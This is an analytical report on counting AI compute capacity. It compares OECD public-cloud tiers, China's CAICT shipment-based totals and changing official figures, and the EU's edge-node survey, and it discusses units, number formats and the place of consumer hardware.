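# Counting distributed and edge-device compute in measures of national AI compute capacity

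## What is national AI compute capacity, and what hardware lies outside data centres?

National AI compute capacity is the computing power a country has for building and running artificial intelligence (AI). Governments plan AI strategies around it, lawmakers limit parts of it, and researchers try to estimate how it is divided among countries. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated from customs records that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China (*Geopolitics of AI*).

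Most measures of national AI compute capacity look at data centres, so whether a chip is counted can depend on where it is. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) tracks which AI chips large cloud companies rent out and where. Its *AI compute* dataset includes the GeForce RTX 3080 Ti, a graphics card that NVIDIA designed for video games. The OECD rates the card as good enough to run AI models and to fine-tune them (adjust a finished model with further training). The card helps identify a place as having AI infrastructure when it is in a cloud provider's data centre, but it usually appears in no statistics when it is in a gamer's home, even though it does the same calculations at the same speed.

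The OECD's *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* (2023) defines national AI compute capacity broadly, as the "totality of resources that can be used to support AI development and use" in pursuit of national policy goals. The OECD lists three places where users find these resources: data centres, the cloud, and "the edge", meaning stand-alone devices such as phones and sensors that run AI models themselves.

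These three places do not divide the hardware cleanly. The cloud is a way of renting machines that stand in data centres, so the two overlap almost entirely. The OECD describes the edge as a place for running models, so a workstation that trains them does not clearly fit any of the three. The same document also gives a narrower working definition of "AI compute", which requires hardware and software to support specialised AI work "in an efficient manner". An old office computer presumably does not meet this requirement. Laptops and workstations for data science do, since the OECD's experts list them at the small end of the range and recommend them as a cheap way to widen access. On paper, then, the definition covers a good deal of hardware outside data centres, though in practice this hardware has tended to be left out. For example, a later OECD post, *The geography of AI compute*, describes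 AI compute as clusters of specialised chips in data centres.

### Units of computing power

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP counts the amount of work, while FLOP/s is a speed, the number of these operations a machine can do per second. Policy documents often confuse the two. A chip that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s does 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP in a day. At full speed, it would take about 317 years to train a model that needs 10^25 FLOP. With 10,000 such chips working together with no loss of efficiency, training would take about 12 days.

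A chip's speed depends on the number format, meaning how many bits it uses for each number. Scientific simulation often needs 64 bits. AI models can work with much less precise numbers, so developers commonly train them in 16-bit or 8-bit formats and run them in 8 or even 4 bits. Shorter numbers take up less memory, and a chip can process more of them at once. The table shows how much the format affects the peak speed of NVIDIA's GeForce RTX 5090, a gaming card from 2025. It also lists peak speeds for the H100, a data-centre chip that is the usual standard of comparison for AI hardware. All the speeds are NVIDIA's own figures.

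| Number format | RTX 5090 (trillion FLOP/s) | H100 (trillion FLOP/s) | RTX 5090 as a share of an H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 1.6 | 34 | 0.05 |
| 32-bit | 105 | 67 | 1.6 |
| 16-bit | 210 | 990 | 0.21 |
| 8-bit | 419 | 1,979 | 0.21 |
| 4-bit | 1,676 | none listed | – |

The 64-bit and 32-bit rows give the speed of the chips' general-purpose cores. The other rows give the speed of their tensor cores, circuits that do the matrix multiplications that make up most of an AI model, when running totals are kept in 32 bits. Keeping the totals in 16 bits doubles the gaming card's 8-bit speed to 838 trillion.

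NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* page advertises a different figure from any of these, "3352 AI TOPS", or trillions of operations per second. This is the card's 4-bit speed, doubled by sparsity, a mode in which the chip skips numbers that software has already set to zero. It is 16 times the card's 16-bit speed and about 2,000 times its 64-bit speed. Manufacturers advertise data-centre chips the same way. NVIDIA lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit format, but the speed without sparsity is half that, as the University of Tübingen's *H100* page for users of its computing cluster explains. Anyone who adds up a country's hardware from such figures has to convert them to one format first for the total to be meaningful.

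Such totals are commonly given in H100-equivalents, which express any stock of hardware as a number of H100s. This report rounds the speed of an H100 to 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit format without sparsity, so about five RTX 5090s make one H100-equivalent. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), which explains Epoch AI's sales estimates, instead compares chips by their highest 8-bit speed. By that rule, one RTX 5090 would count as 0.42 of an H100, twice its value in 16-bit format. Epoch's data do not include the RTX 5090, because they exclude gaming cards, along with the chips in self-driving cars.

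Five gaming cards match an H100 only in arithmetic. Each has 32 gigabytes of memory against the H100's 80, so a model that fits on one H100 may have to be split across several cards, which must then pass data to each other. H100s in one server exchange data over a dedicated link at up to 900 gigabytes per second, compared with 128 through the standard slot that a gaming card plugs into. Epoch AI responded to this kind of problem in November 2026 with an Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. The OECD's experts had already concluded in 2023 that AI compute was too complex for any single unit to capture fully. H100-equivalents are still useful for a rough sense of scale, but not as a guarantee of what the machines can do.

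How much a device can contribute also depends on the kind of work. Training builds a model by adjusting its internal numbers over many passes through data. Inference is running the trained model to get an answer. One training run takes far more computation than one answer and requires chips to share results constantly, so it mostly happens on large central machines. But developers train a model only a few times and users may query it for years, so inference usually takes more compute over a model's lifetime, according to OECD analysts. A phone that could never train a large model may still do a useful share of inference.

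### Five groups of hardware

Outside the large data centres of cloud companies and AI developers, the hardware falls roughly into five groups.

Firms, universities, hospitals and public agencies have their own server rooms, which hold anything from one server to a few racks. They use them to fine-tune models, train smaller ones, and run models on data they do not want to send elsewhere. According to the OECD, governments in Thailand and Indonesia have helped universities install several smaller AI clusters instead of concentrating the money in one big machine. Whether such a cluster counts as a server room or a small data centre is partly a matter of judgement.

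Edge nodes are small server installations close to their users, in a company building, at a telecoms site or in a local data centre. Telecoms operators, cloud companies and industrial firms own them. Their AI work is mainly inference that needs a faster response than a distant data centre can provide, such as checking camera images on a production line. The same equipment in a basement might qualify as either an edge node or a server room, but the European Union counts edge nodes separately.

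Workstations and gaming cards belong to households, freelancers, studios and employers. They are the most capable hardware that individuals commonly own, and people use them to run and fine-tune open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) and to train small models for study or research. For these uses, memory often matters more than speed. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) gives the example of Apple's M3 Ultra, a desktop platform with up to 512 gigabytes of memory, enough to run the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-R1.

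Phones, ordinary laptops and cars are far more numerous than workstations and gaming machines, but each is much weaker for AI, although some cars carry powerful chips for automated driving. Individuals own most of these devices, though employers own many of the laptops. The devices run small models for speech recognition, photo editing, translation or driver assistance. Some also help train models through federated learning, in which each device improves a shared model on its own data and sends back only the changes to the model. Workstations, gaming machines, phones, laptops and cars are all "personal devices" when an individual owns them or one worker uses them.

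A pooled network connects many separately owned machines over the internet to work on a shared task, with or without paying their owners. The best-known example is Folding@home, whose volunteers lend their computers to simulate how proteins move. According to Kryś and colleagues, at its peak it used about 280,000 graphics processors and 4.8 million ordinary processors, and became the first pool to pass 10^18 FLOP/s. The graphics processors made up about one in eighteen of the processors but supplied some 94% of the speed. Kryś and colleagues warn against applying this total speed to AI, which is a very different workload. Newer networks do run AI models, and some train them.

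A pooled network owns little or no hardware. Its machines are in homes, offices, server rooms and sometimes data centres, so a statistician who adds the network's capacity to a count of household graphics cards counts many of the cards twice. It makes more sense to treat pooling as a way of using hardware in the other four groups. Pools also cross borders, so a German volunteer's card may be part of an American-run network. The card is German hardware by location, but the network's managers decide what it computes. The OECD raises the same difficulty for cloud servers owned by foreign companies, and leaves each country to decide what counts as domestic.

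### Capacity on paper, capacity within reach, and work done

Nominal capacity is the simplest quantity to calculate. It is the number of devices of each type multiplied by the manufacturer's peak speed for that type, summed over all types:

nominal capacity = Σ (number of devices × peak speed per device)

The choice between measuring capacity and measuring use has a long history in statistics on information technology. In *Methodological and Statistical Background on The World's Technological Capacity*, López and Hilbert (2012) estimated the world's computation from installed capacity, the most that the machines could do, but for communication they counted only the bits that people actually transmitted. They chose these measures because figures existed on the use of telephones and broadcasts, while little comparable existed for processors.

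The capacity that someone could call on is smaller, and it depends on who wants to use it. A cloud customer can rent an idle data-centre chip within minutes, but most laptops are unavailable because their owners have never offered them for rent. Even in data centres, a chip's owner and user can differ. Epoch AI tracks who owns the chips in *AI Chip Owners*, warning that most leading AI developers do not own the ones they use, and separately estimates the developers' own use in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*. A rental market connects owners and users of data-centre chips, but the market for renting personal devices is small.

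Computation actually done is measured in total FLOP over a period, while the other two quantities are speeds. In an illustrative case, the owner of an RTX 5090 lends it to a pooled network for eight hours each night. The card's nominal capacity is 0.21 H100-equivalents, and the network has access to a third of that, averaged over the day. If the network has work for the card during three of the eight hours, and the card runs at 40% of its peak speed, it does about 9 × 10^17 FLOP for the network. That is one-twentieth of what it would do in a full day at peak speed. A report on national capacity could correctly give any of these three figures.

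Adding up the speeds of separate machines can also be misleading. The Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, lists each system's theoretical peak speed and the speed it reached on a test. The OECD totals the tested speeds by country, but cautions that ten supercomputers are not equivalent to one with the same combined speed, because a job cannot run across all ten. This limitation would apply even more strongly to ten million phones.

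"Effective compute" here means the useful computation that a stock of hardware delivers for a stated task after all losses. In much AI research, the term instead means compute adjusted for better algorithms. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the usual formula, training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from new methods. If a new technique reaches the same ability with half the computation, effective compute doubles with no new chips. An older Epoch AI page, *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, contrasts "physical FLOP" with "effective FLOP" in the same sense.

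Those losses can be very large. Kryś and colleagues describe machines training a model together over the internet that, at each step, compute for 4 seconds and then spend 60 seconds exchanging results, so they do useful work only 6.25% of the time. If they exchange results once every 500 steps, as newer training methods allow, the share rises above 97% with the same chips and the same nominal capacity.

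### Distributed and decentralised training

People often use "distributed training" and "decentralised training" interchangeably, but the difference matters when deciding whose hardware to count. "Distributed" once meant only that training ran on several chips, which is now true of every large model. Kryś and colleagues propose reserving the term for training across physically distant sites under one coordinating organisation. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 this way, each using several data centres. The main reason is that several medium-sized sites may be easier to supply with electricity than one very large site. Because the chips in such a run are in data centres, existing measures can already count them.

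In the same proposal, decentralised training uses compute from a community of contributors, with no central entity in charge. Kryś and colleagues give the example of INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that the start-up Prime Intellect and its contributors trained over the internet on machines on several continents. They acknowledge that no training network had yet become fully decentralised. In most, a central server still merged the results or a company still assigned the work. Ownership is a more practical test for measuring capacity, so decentralised training here means training one model over the internet on machines that belong to many owners, whether or not anyone coordinates them.

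Contributors to a decentralised run can bring racks of data-centre chips as well as home computers, so the size of the run alone is weak evidence of how much personal hardware took part. Kryś and colleagues did not try to work out how large such a run could become, but they asked for a precise estimate of the computing power that a network could gather from consumer graphics cards and from small and medium-sized clusters.

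## Which hardware do the OECD and China count?

To measure computing power, the OECD records where large cloud companies offer AI chips, while China adds up the speeds of servers and supercomputers. Both leave out personal devices, so neither count can show how much computing power a network could gather from gaming cards in people's homes.

### How the OECD came to count only the public cloud

Around the beginning of 2021, the OECD set up a task force to measure AI compute. The task force hoped to produce a single metric that governments could compare across countries. One member, the former OpenAI policy director Jack Clark, told the technology news site VentureBeat that compute should be measured as electricity and oil are, because it would be difficult to make policy about either if no one measured them.

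The task force planned to start with the data centres and supercomputers that government agencies own and run, then move on to state-owned AI clouds. It left out military systems, edge devices and the public cloud services of companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. VentureBeat reported no specific reason for leaving out edge devices, but noted that private businesses had no obligation to share data. Some projects were hard to classify. The state-owned oil company Saudi Aramco, for example, had just agreed a partnership with Google Cloud, and the task force still had to decide whether to count the resulting capacity as Saudi.

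By 2023 the OECD had a definition of AI compute broad enough to include phones and laptops, but it had little data. In its blueprint that year, the OECD reported that standardised, validated figures were not widely available. A few companies dominated the market for chips, software and cloud services, and some treated figures on countries and customers as trade secrets. The OECD's survey drew only 118 complete responses. In the blueprint, the OECD also called for measuring AI compute separately from general-purpose compute. That is easier for a rack of AI chips than for a laptop, which may run an AI model for a few minutes a day and do office work the rest of the time.

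The OECD used the Top500 supercomputer ranking as a rough interim proxy for national AI compute capacity. In November 2022, China had 32% of the listed machines and the United States 25%, but the United States had 44% of the total tested speed and China 11%. Entry to the list is voluntary, so a country can have fast machines that do not appear on it.

The next attempt was the OECD's *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence*, a 2025 working paper by Lehdonvirta and colleagues. It covers only the public cloud, which the first plan had excluded, and drops the government data centres that were supposed to come first. The OECD says it chose the public cloud because small firms, universities and public agencies can all rent from it, and because it plays a central role in generative AI. The public cloud is also easier to measure, since there is often no public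 data on private clusters and government facilities.

The last reason probably explains a good deal. Between 2021 and 2025, the OECD reversed its view of what it could realistically count, but not its idea of what belongs in national compute capacity. It left out edge devices both times. It also leaves out some hardware that meets its own description of public cloud compute, which is on-demand services that commercial providers offer to the general public. A company that rents out other people's gaming cards over the internet would seem to qualify, but the OECD collects data only from a short list of large providers.

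### How the cloud count works

The OECD first tried the method in 2023 on six providers. It found 187 cloud regions, the geographic areas into which providers divide their services, in 39 economies. Thirteen OECD countries had cloud chips suitable for training advanced models, and four more had chips suitable only for running them. The other 21 members had no public cloud AI compute by this measure.

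The current version is automated and more detailed. It works with availability zones, the smallest locations that a customer can choose. A region has one or more zones, and a zone may contain several data centres. The count proceeds in five steps:

1. Software queries the public interfaces of seven providers (Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the European company Exoscale) for a list of their zones.
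2. For each zone, it retrieves the types of machine on offer and the model of AI chip or graphics processor in each.
3. The OECD assigns each chip model to one of four tiers. Tier 1 chips can train, fine-tune and run AI models, tier 2 chips can fine-tune and run them, tier 3 chips can only run them, and tier 4 chips are unsuitable for AI.
4. Each zone receives the tier of its best chip. Zones with no such chips form a fifth category.
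5. The OECD works out what share of each country's zones falls in each tier, and in how many zones each chip model appears.

Providers do not reveal through these interfaces how many chips they have, so a zone with eight H100s gets the same score as a zone with 80,000. A country can even have a higher share than one with more computing power. If one country has two small zones, both in tier 1, and another has ten large zones, six of them in tier 1, the first scores 100% and the second 60%, although the second may have hundreds of times as much computing power.

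The method works reasonably well as a narrower measure of whether someone can rent a chip of a given quality inside a country. Ignoring gaming cards at home makes sense for that purpose, since a stranger usually cannot rent them. But the method leaves these cards out regardless of their capability. The OECD puts the GeForce RTX 3080 Ti gaming card in tier 2, alongside data-centre chips such as NVIDIA's A10 and V100, yet a million RTX 3080 Tis in a country's homes would not change its score.

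The OECD plans to add more providers to its data, including Huawei, Oracle and CoreWeave, as well as estimates of energy consumption and data-centre capacity. Those estimates would show roughly how much compute there is, but still only in data centres.

### China's formula

China has published totals for years. Many of them come from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Its method is set out in CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* (2021), which divides computing power into three parts. "Basic" computing power comes from general-purpose servers, "intelligent" computing power from AI chips, and the rest from supercomputers. For the basic and intelligent parts, CAICT uses the same formula:

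computing power in a given year = Σ over the last six years (units shipped in the year × average speed of a unit that year)

CAICT uses a six-year period because that is the usual service life of a server under Chinese asset standards. It takes supercomputers from the Top500 and a similar Chinese ranking, and adds data from manufacturers. For 2020 it counted a total of 135 EFLOPS, made up of 77 of basic computing power, 56 of intelligent computing power and 2 of supercomputing power. One EFLOPS is 10^18 FLOP/s, and CAICT converted all the figures to 32-bit format before adding them.

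The result is a nominal capacity, calculated as if every server from the last six years were still in use and every older one were gone. Unlike the OECD's method, CAICT's gives an amount and does not depend on where the hardware is. A server in a hospital basement adds as much to the total as an identical server in one of Alibaba's data centres. In principle, CAICT therefore counts company server rooms, but its total does not separate them from other sites.

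In a footnote to the 2021 paper, CAICT excludes personal, desktop, terminal and edge computing (terminals are end-user devices such as phones). Its only stated reason is that its statistics mainly cover "more intensive and larger-scale forms of computing power". This describes the scope more than it justifies it, since CAICT does not argue that small devices are too slow to matter, too hard to count, or unavailable to anyone but their owners.

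CAICT would have had difficulty making the first of those arguments from its own figures. It equates one EFLOPS with about 250,000 ordinary two-processor servers or two million ordinary notebook computers, so eight notebooks are roughly as fast as one server. At that rate, 100 million notebooks would have added 50 EFLOPS to China's total for 2020, an increase of 37%. The same paper cites a forecast by the market research firm IDC that terminals and edge computing would process more than half of the world's new data by 2025. There are better reasons to leave notebooks out, mainly that nobody can put 100 million of them to work on one task, but CAICT does not mention this one.

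Excluding "edge" computing is also harder than the footnote suggests. Many edge nodes run on ordinary servers, and shipment figures do not show where buyers install them, so the total probably includes some edge nodes counted as general-purpose servers.

The next edition, CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index (2022)* (2022), estimates intelligent computing power from shipments of AI servers, where the 2021 edition used shipments of AI chips. The footnotes that define the three parts no longer mention the exclusion, but the formula still leaves out laptops, phones and gaming cards because it adds up only servers and supercomputers. The switch to server shipments may have narrowed the count a little, since chip shipments could have included AI chips in workstations.

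Two later CAICT editions, *中国算力发展指数白皮书（2023年）* (2023) and *先进计算暨算力发展指数蓝皮书（2024年）* (2025), again describe the stock as general-purpose and AI servers shipped over six years. The 2024 edition names cloud, edge and terminal devices as parts of "advanced computing", but CAICT discusses small devices as technology and leaves them out of the total.

### Two totals for the same country

Since 2022, CAICT has published a second, lower total alongside its own, which is based on equipment shipments. The second total, called "infrastructure" computing power, covers data centres, AI computing centres and supercomputing centres. CAICT credits the 2021 figure to the ministry. The table compares the two totals.

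| Year | Infrastructure total (EFLOPS) | Equipment total (EFLOPS) | General-purpose servers shipped in six years (millions) | AI servers shipped in six years (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 140 | 202 | 19.6 | 0.50 |
| 2022 | 180 | 302 | 20.9 | 0.82 |
| 2023 | 230 | 435 | 21.9 | 1.14 |

The equipment total was 44% higher than the infrastructure total in 2021 and 89% higher in 2023. Hardly any country measures the computing power of server rooms outside data centres, but it seems to explain only a small part of the 2021 difference. According to CAICT, data centres had 19 million servers in use that year, while manufacturers had shipped about 20.1 million of both kinds over six years. That leaves only about a million servers, or 5%, outside data centres, and this figure is rough because some servers in data centres may be more than six years old.

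Still, a small number of servers could account for the whole gap if they were AI servers. Dividing CAICT's totals by its shipments gives about 208 trillion FLOP/s for an average AI server and about 5 trillion for a general-purpose one. The gap of 62 EFLOPS therefore equals the capacity of about 300,000 AI servers, out of the 500,000 shipped. Many companies may have kept their AI servers in places that the ministry did not count, but it is at least as likely that the ministry assumed lower speeds or counted AI centres more strictly. It is impossible to tell which from the published totals, so the difference between them is not a usable estimate of the computing capacity in China's server rooms.

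It is similarly unclear whether the infrastructure total includes edge sites. A companion report, CAICT's *中国综合算力评价白皮书（2023年）* (2023), lists edge data centres among the infrastructure that China is developing. However, its footnote on the 180 EFLOPS total mentions only general, AI and supercomputing capacity. These categories classify machines by use, so they don't show where the machines are.

These choices also affect international comparisons. CAICT put China's share of the world's AI computing power at 45% in 2021, against 28% for the United States. Epoch AI estimates that China accounts for about 10% of the AI compute added since 2022. The figures cover different periods, so they don't directly contradict each other, but a government could cite CAICT's to argue that China is far ahead or Epoch AI's to argue that it is far behind.

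### From 90 to 1,590 EFLOPS in a year

Official figures for China's AI computing power have recently jumped by more than new hardware alone can explain. China Daily's *China charging ahead in computing power* (2025) gives the ministry's figure for the end of 2024 as 90 EFLOPS, out of a national total of 280. A few months later, People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *Intelligent Computing Leadership, Computing Power Network Collaboration, and Green, Low-Carbon Development* (2025) cited the same ministry for a figure of 748 EFLOPS in the first quarter of 2025. Gao's *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* (2026) reports an official figure of 1.59 million PFLOPS, or 1,590 EFLOPS, for the end of 2025. Taken at face value, these figures mean that China's AI computing power grew almost 18-fold in a year.

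The number format of China's figures changed over time. The National Data Administration's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025) also gives the 280 EFLOPS total and labels it as 32-bit, so the 90 EFLOPS within it should be 32-bit as well. The same agency's figure for the end of 2025 is 16-bit. The 748 EFLOPS figure has no stated format, but People's Posts and Telecommunications News describes it as 35% of the country's total. That would make the total about 2,140 EFLOPS, more than seven times the total of three months earlier. Most likely, the 748 is a 16-bit figure and the 35% comes from the 32-bit statistics, since China's plan for 2025 was to raise AI compute to 35% of a 300 EFLOPS total.

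The best evidence on how much of the increase in the figures was growth in computing power is an estimate for 2024 from outside the government. The journalist Gu reported that IDC and the server maker Inspur put China's AI computing power that year at 725.3 EFLOPS. This is about eight times the official figure of 90 EFLOPS for the same year, a gap that comes purely from differences in counting. The table compares the four AI figures.

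| Date | AI computing power (EFLOPS) | Number format | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 90 | 32-bit, as part of the 280 total | China Daily |
| 2024 | 725 | not stated | Gu, from IDC and Inspur |
| First quarter of 2025 | 748 | not stated, probably 16-bit | People's Posts and Telecommunications News |
| End of 2025 | 1,590 | 16-bit | Gao |

If the IDC figure is comparable with the official one for the end of 2025, AI computing power grew by a factor of about 2.2 during 2025, and the factor of eight from counting differences accounts for the rest of the apparent 18-fold increase. IDC had forecast growth of only 43% for the year. If that forecast was right, counting differences would account for a factor of more than 12. On these figures, computing power grew between 1.4-fold and 2.2-fold, and most of the apparent increase came from a change in how China counted.

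Number format alone could produce a difference this large. In the Henan provincial government's *China's intelligent computing power to grow over 40% in 2025* (2025), Chen Zhi of the chip company Moore Threads says that going from 16 to 8 bits doubles computing efficiency. Going from 32 to 16 bits can make a much larger difference. An H100's tensor cores are about 15 times as fast in 16-bit format as its general-purpose cores are in 32-bit, so the measured capacity of a stock consisting only of H100s would rise about 15-fold if a statistician switched from the 32-bit figure to the 16-bit one.

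Format may not explain the whole difference, though. CAICT attributes two-thirds of its 2023 equipment total, or about 290 EFLOPS, to AI, which is more than three times the ministry's figure for the end of 2024. CAICT converted its AI figures to 32-bit format in 2021 and 2022. If it still did so for 2023, the ministry must also have counted fewer machines or assumed lower speeds for them. Separating these effects properly would require a list of the chips in each total.

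The regional figures show the same confusion. People's Posts and Telecommunications News reports that the eight hubs of China's programme to build data centres in its western regions had 215.5 EFLOPS of computing power in early 2025, 80.8% of it for AI. The hubs alone would therefore have had 174 EFLOPS of AI computing power, nearly twice the official figure for the whole country three months earlier.

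The figure for the end of 2025 is the easiest of these to compare internationally, because its format is given as 16-bit. It corresponds to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents. In August 2025, the AI company DeepSeek announced that it had designed an 8-bit format for the next generation of Chinese chips. If official statistics adopt an 8-bit format, the reported total could double again without any new hardware.

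### Giving computing resources an address

An action plan for connecting computing resources, which the ministry adopted in 2025, could eventually give China a different way of counting them. CAICT's *智能算力服务研究报告（2026年）* (2026) describes the plan, which is meant to let customers find and use spare capacity across companies and regions. To make this possible, every resource on offer needs a standard identifier, which CAICT compares to a web address. The identifier would record what kind of hardware the resource has, where it is and how to reach it over the network.

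The plan calls for a system of standards and identifiers by the end of 2026, along with national, regional and industry platforms that connect the public computing resources of China's leading computing companies. By 2028, standard connections should cover public computing resources nearly everywhere in the country. "Public" seems to mean open to outside customers rather than state-owned, since the plan includes private companies.

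A register like this would list actual resources, whereas CAICT's formula estimates them from six years of sales. It could also show how much of the national total outside users can access. *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), a page from China's trade promotion council (CCPIT), gives an early indication. It reports that a national trial platform was monitoring 1,129 computing facilities and could assign work to 110,000 PFLOPS of their capacity. If that figure is also in 16-bit format, it is about 7% of the AI computing power China reported for the end of 2025.

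Smaller hardware could enter the register if someone offers it for use. According to CAICT, telecoms operators are already bringing other owners' idle computing power onto their platforms, and a network in Shenzhen pools idle graphics processors for animation and design companies. CAICT also expects demand to move from training, which needs concentrated hardware, to inference, which can use scattered machines. But the plan's targets concern companies that sell computing power, so a gaming card would get an identifier only if its owner, or a business acting for the owner, offered its computing power for sale.

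## What does the European Union's count of edge nodes show?

China leaves edge computing out of its totals, but in December 2022 the European Union (EU) set a goal of at least 10,000 "climate-neutral highly secure" edge nodes by 2030, as part of its Digital Decade programme. The European Commission's *State of the Digital Decade 2026* (2026) puts the number at 7,451 at the end of 2025. Nearly nine in ten of these nodes are small installations on company premises, each filling about half a server rack. The count therefore gives some idea of how widely companies have installed edge equipment, but very little of how much computing power that equipment has.

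### What qualifies as a node

The 2022 decision defines edge nodes as networked data-processing capacity "close to or in the physical endpoint" where data originates. Read literally, this could cover a phone or a car. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2023/1353* (2023) uses a narrower definition for the count. It defines a node as a server, or a set of connected computing resources, that responds in under 20 milliseconds and belongs to an "edge computing infrastructure", typically in an edge data centre. Personal devices are excluded because they aren't part of such an infrastructure, even if, like a gaming computer, they respond to their owners much faster than that.

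The 20-millisecond limit is loose. The target itself calls for access within "a few milliseconds", and even ordinary cloud data centres can respond in under 20. According to the European Commission, a round trip from Poland to Frankfurt on Microsoft's cloud network takes about 10 to 15 milliseconds. A large data centre in Frankfurt could therefore meet the limit for a company in Warsaw if the company's own connection added only a few milliseconds. In practice, whether hardware counts as an edge node depends mostly on whether someone regards it as edge infrastructure.

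A node must also meet two requirements unrelated to speed. According to the European Commission, its operator must run it efficiently enough to reach a net-zero carbon impact, and must protect it physically and against cyberattacks. The 2023 definition did not include these requirements, and the Commission acknowledged at the time that it needed a better indicator. The European Commission's *DESI 2026 methodological note* (2026) includes both. They make sense for a policy on sustainable infrastructure, but a server that fails both can do the same AI work as one that meets them.

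The count has four categories. On-premise nodes are at the site of the company that uses them. *Edge Data Centres*, by STL Partners, a consultancy that helps produce the count, describes such installations as anything from one or two servers to a single rack. "Far edge" usually means equipment very close to users, for example at mobile phone masts, and "near edge" means larger sites further back in the network. In-country edge data centres are the largest of the four.

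| Category | Nodes at the end of 2025 | Share of all nodes |
|---|---|---|
| On-premise | about 6,630 | 89% |
| In-country edge data centres | about 450 | 6% |
| Near edge | 295 | 4% |
| Far edge | 67 | 1% |

The Commission gives percentages for the first two categories and counts for the other two, and the remaining figures in the table can be calculated from the total.

### A telephone survey and a German ratio

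The count comes from the Edge Observatory, a study funded by the European Commission and carried out by a consortium led by the consultancy Technopolis Group. In 2025 the Observatory changed its method, and it now interviews IT managers by telephone. It has more than 430 valid responses from all 27 member states, and its sample is stratified by location, industry and company size.

A sample of 430 is reasonable for the EU as a whole but thin for individual countries. In a simple random sample of that size, a result of 50% has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. If the respondents were spread evenly over 27 countries, each country would have about 16, and the margin would be about 25 points. Larger countries presumably had more respondents, but the Commission's figure of 1,771 on-premise nodes for Germany still looks far more precise than it can be.

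To get from survey answers to a number of nodes, the Observatory uses Eurostat's statistics on companies and a ratio of nodes to sites from Germany's Federal Statistical Office. The Commission explains that no equivalent figure exists for the whole EU. The calculation is probably something like this:

on-premise nodes = sites of large companies × share of sites with edge equipment × nodes per equipped site

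An error in the German ratio would carry over directly to the count for the other 26 countries, which have about 4,860 of the on-premise nodes. The ratio could just as easily be too low for them as too high. If it were 50% too high, for example, the correct number outside Germany would be about 3,240, and the EU total would fall from 7,451 to about 5,800.

The on-premise figure covers only enterprises with at least 250 employees. It excludes the great majority of European companies, including many small manufacturers and laboratories that might well keep a server next to their machines. Their equipment fits the definition but is left out because there is no estimate of it.

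For public nodes, meaning those in the other three categories, the Observatory relies on Data Center Map, a commercial directory. The European Commission's *Edge Deployment Data Report* (2024) says that large data-centre companies use the directory and update it themselves. This probably works better for operators with space to sell than for a telecoms company that has put a few servers in an exchange for its own use. Connect Europe's *State of Digital Communications 2026* (2026), a telecoms industry report, estimates that European operators had about 750 edge nodes at the end of 2024. The Commission's near-edge and far-edge categories together contain 362 a year later. The two figures differ in scope, since the industry's covers Europe and not just the EU, and some operators' nodes may be in the Commission's data-centre category. Still, there seems to be no agreed count even for telecoms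 operators, whose networks regulators already follow closely.

National statistics might eventually improve on this. Slovenia is setting up its own indicator with the national communications agency, according to the OECD's *Establishment of Edge nodes indicators* (2025).

### Faster growth, or a new way of counting?

With its older method, the Observatory put the number of nodes at 498 in 2022 and 1,836 in 2024. The Commission calls the 2025 figure of 7,451 a break in the series and warns against comparing it with the earlier figures, which would suggest that the number had quadrupled in a year.

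The change of method had a large effect on the national figures. In the older series, Germany had 652 nodes in 2024 and France had 532, a ratio of 1.2 to 1. In the new one, Germany has 1,771 on-premise nodes and France has 737, a ratio of 2.4 to 1. Poland's count rose from 82 nodes of all kinds to 536 on company premises alone. Companies can't have installed equipment fast enough to produce these changes in a year or so.

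The Commission now projects about 14,000 qualifying nodes by 2030 and expects to reach the target of 10,000 in 2028, two years early. The date depends heavily on the starting count. Growth from 7,451 to 14,000 nodes in five years is about 13.5% a year. If the count started at 5,800, as in the German ratio example, the same growth rate would not reach 10,000 until 2030.

The climate and security tests make a bigger difference. The Commission estimates that large companies had more than 17,000 on-premise nodes at the end of 2025 if these tests are ignored, so at most about 39% passed. The EU already has well over 10,000 edge nodes, but fewer than 10,000 qualify. An estimate of computing capacity should start from the 17,000, because whether a server's electricity is clean doesn't affect its capacity. The tests may still change, since the European Commission's *Edge Observatory Workshop* (2026)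 had both criteria on its agenda in May.

Under the target, nodes are also supposed to give businesses fast access wherever they are, which a single total cannot measure. Germany, France and the Netherlands have 51% of the public nodes, with clusters around Frankfurt, Paris and Amsterdam, where there are already many large data centres. Rural areas are among the lowest priorities for new nodes.

### Why the public nodes do not add up

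The Commission reports "around 1,032" public nodes for 2025, but its own percentages imply fewer. If 89% of 7,451 nodes are on-premise, about 820 are public. Rounding could put the figure between about 780 and 860, still well short of 1,032. The total does not seem to be the problem, because the four categories add up to about 7,440.

The most likely explanation is that the 1,032 includes public nodes that fail the climate and security tests. The methodological note cites one Observatory report for the analysis of public nodes and another for whether nodes are public or private. The European Commission lists one set of Observatory reports on market trends and international comparisons, and another on deployment "with sustainability and security dimensions". A number from the first set could easily have been reported alongside percentages from the second.

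This explanation fits the projection for 2030 less well. On-premise nodes make up 84% of the roughly 14,000 nodes projected, which leaves about 2,240 public nodes, but the Commission projects more than 3,500. If the difference consisted of nodes that fail the tests, the share of public nodes that pass would fall from 79% to 64%, and it is hard to see why newer sites would be dirtier or less secure. The two reports may instead use different projections. Until the Commission clarifies this, about 820 is the safer figure for public nodes within the total of 7,451.

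### Half a rack counts as much as a data centre

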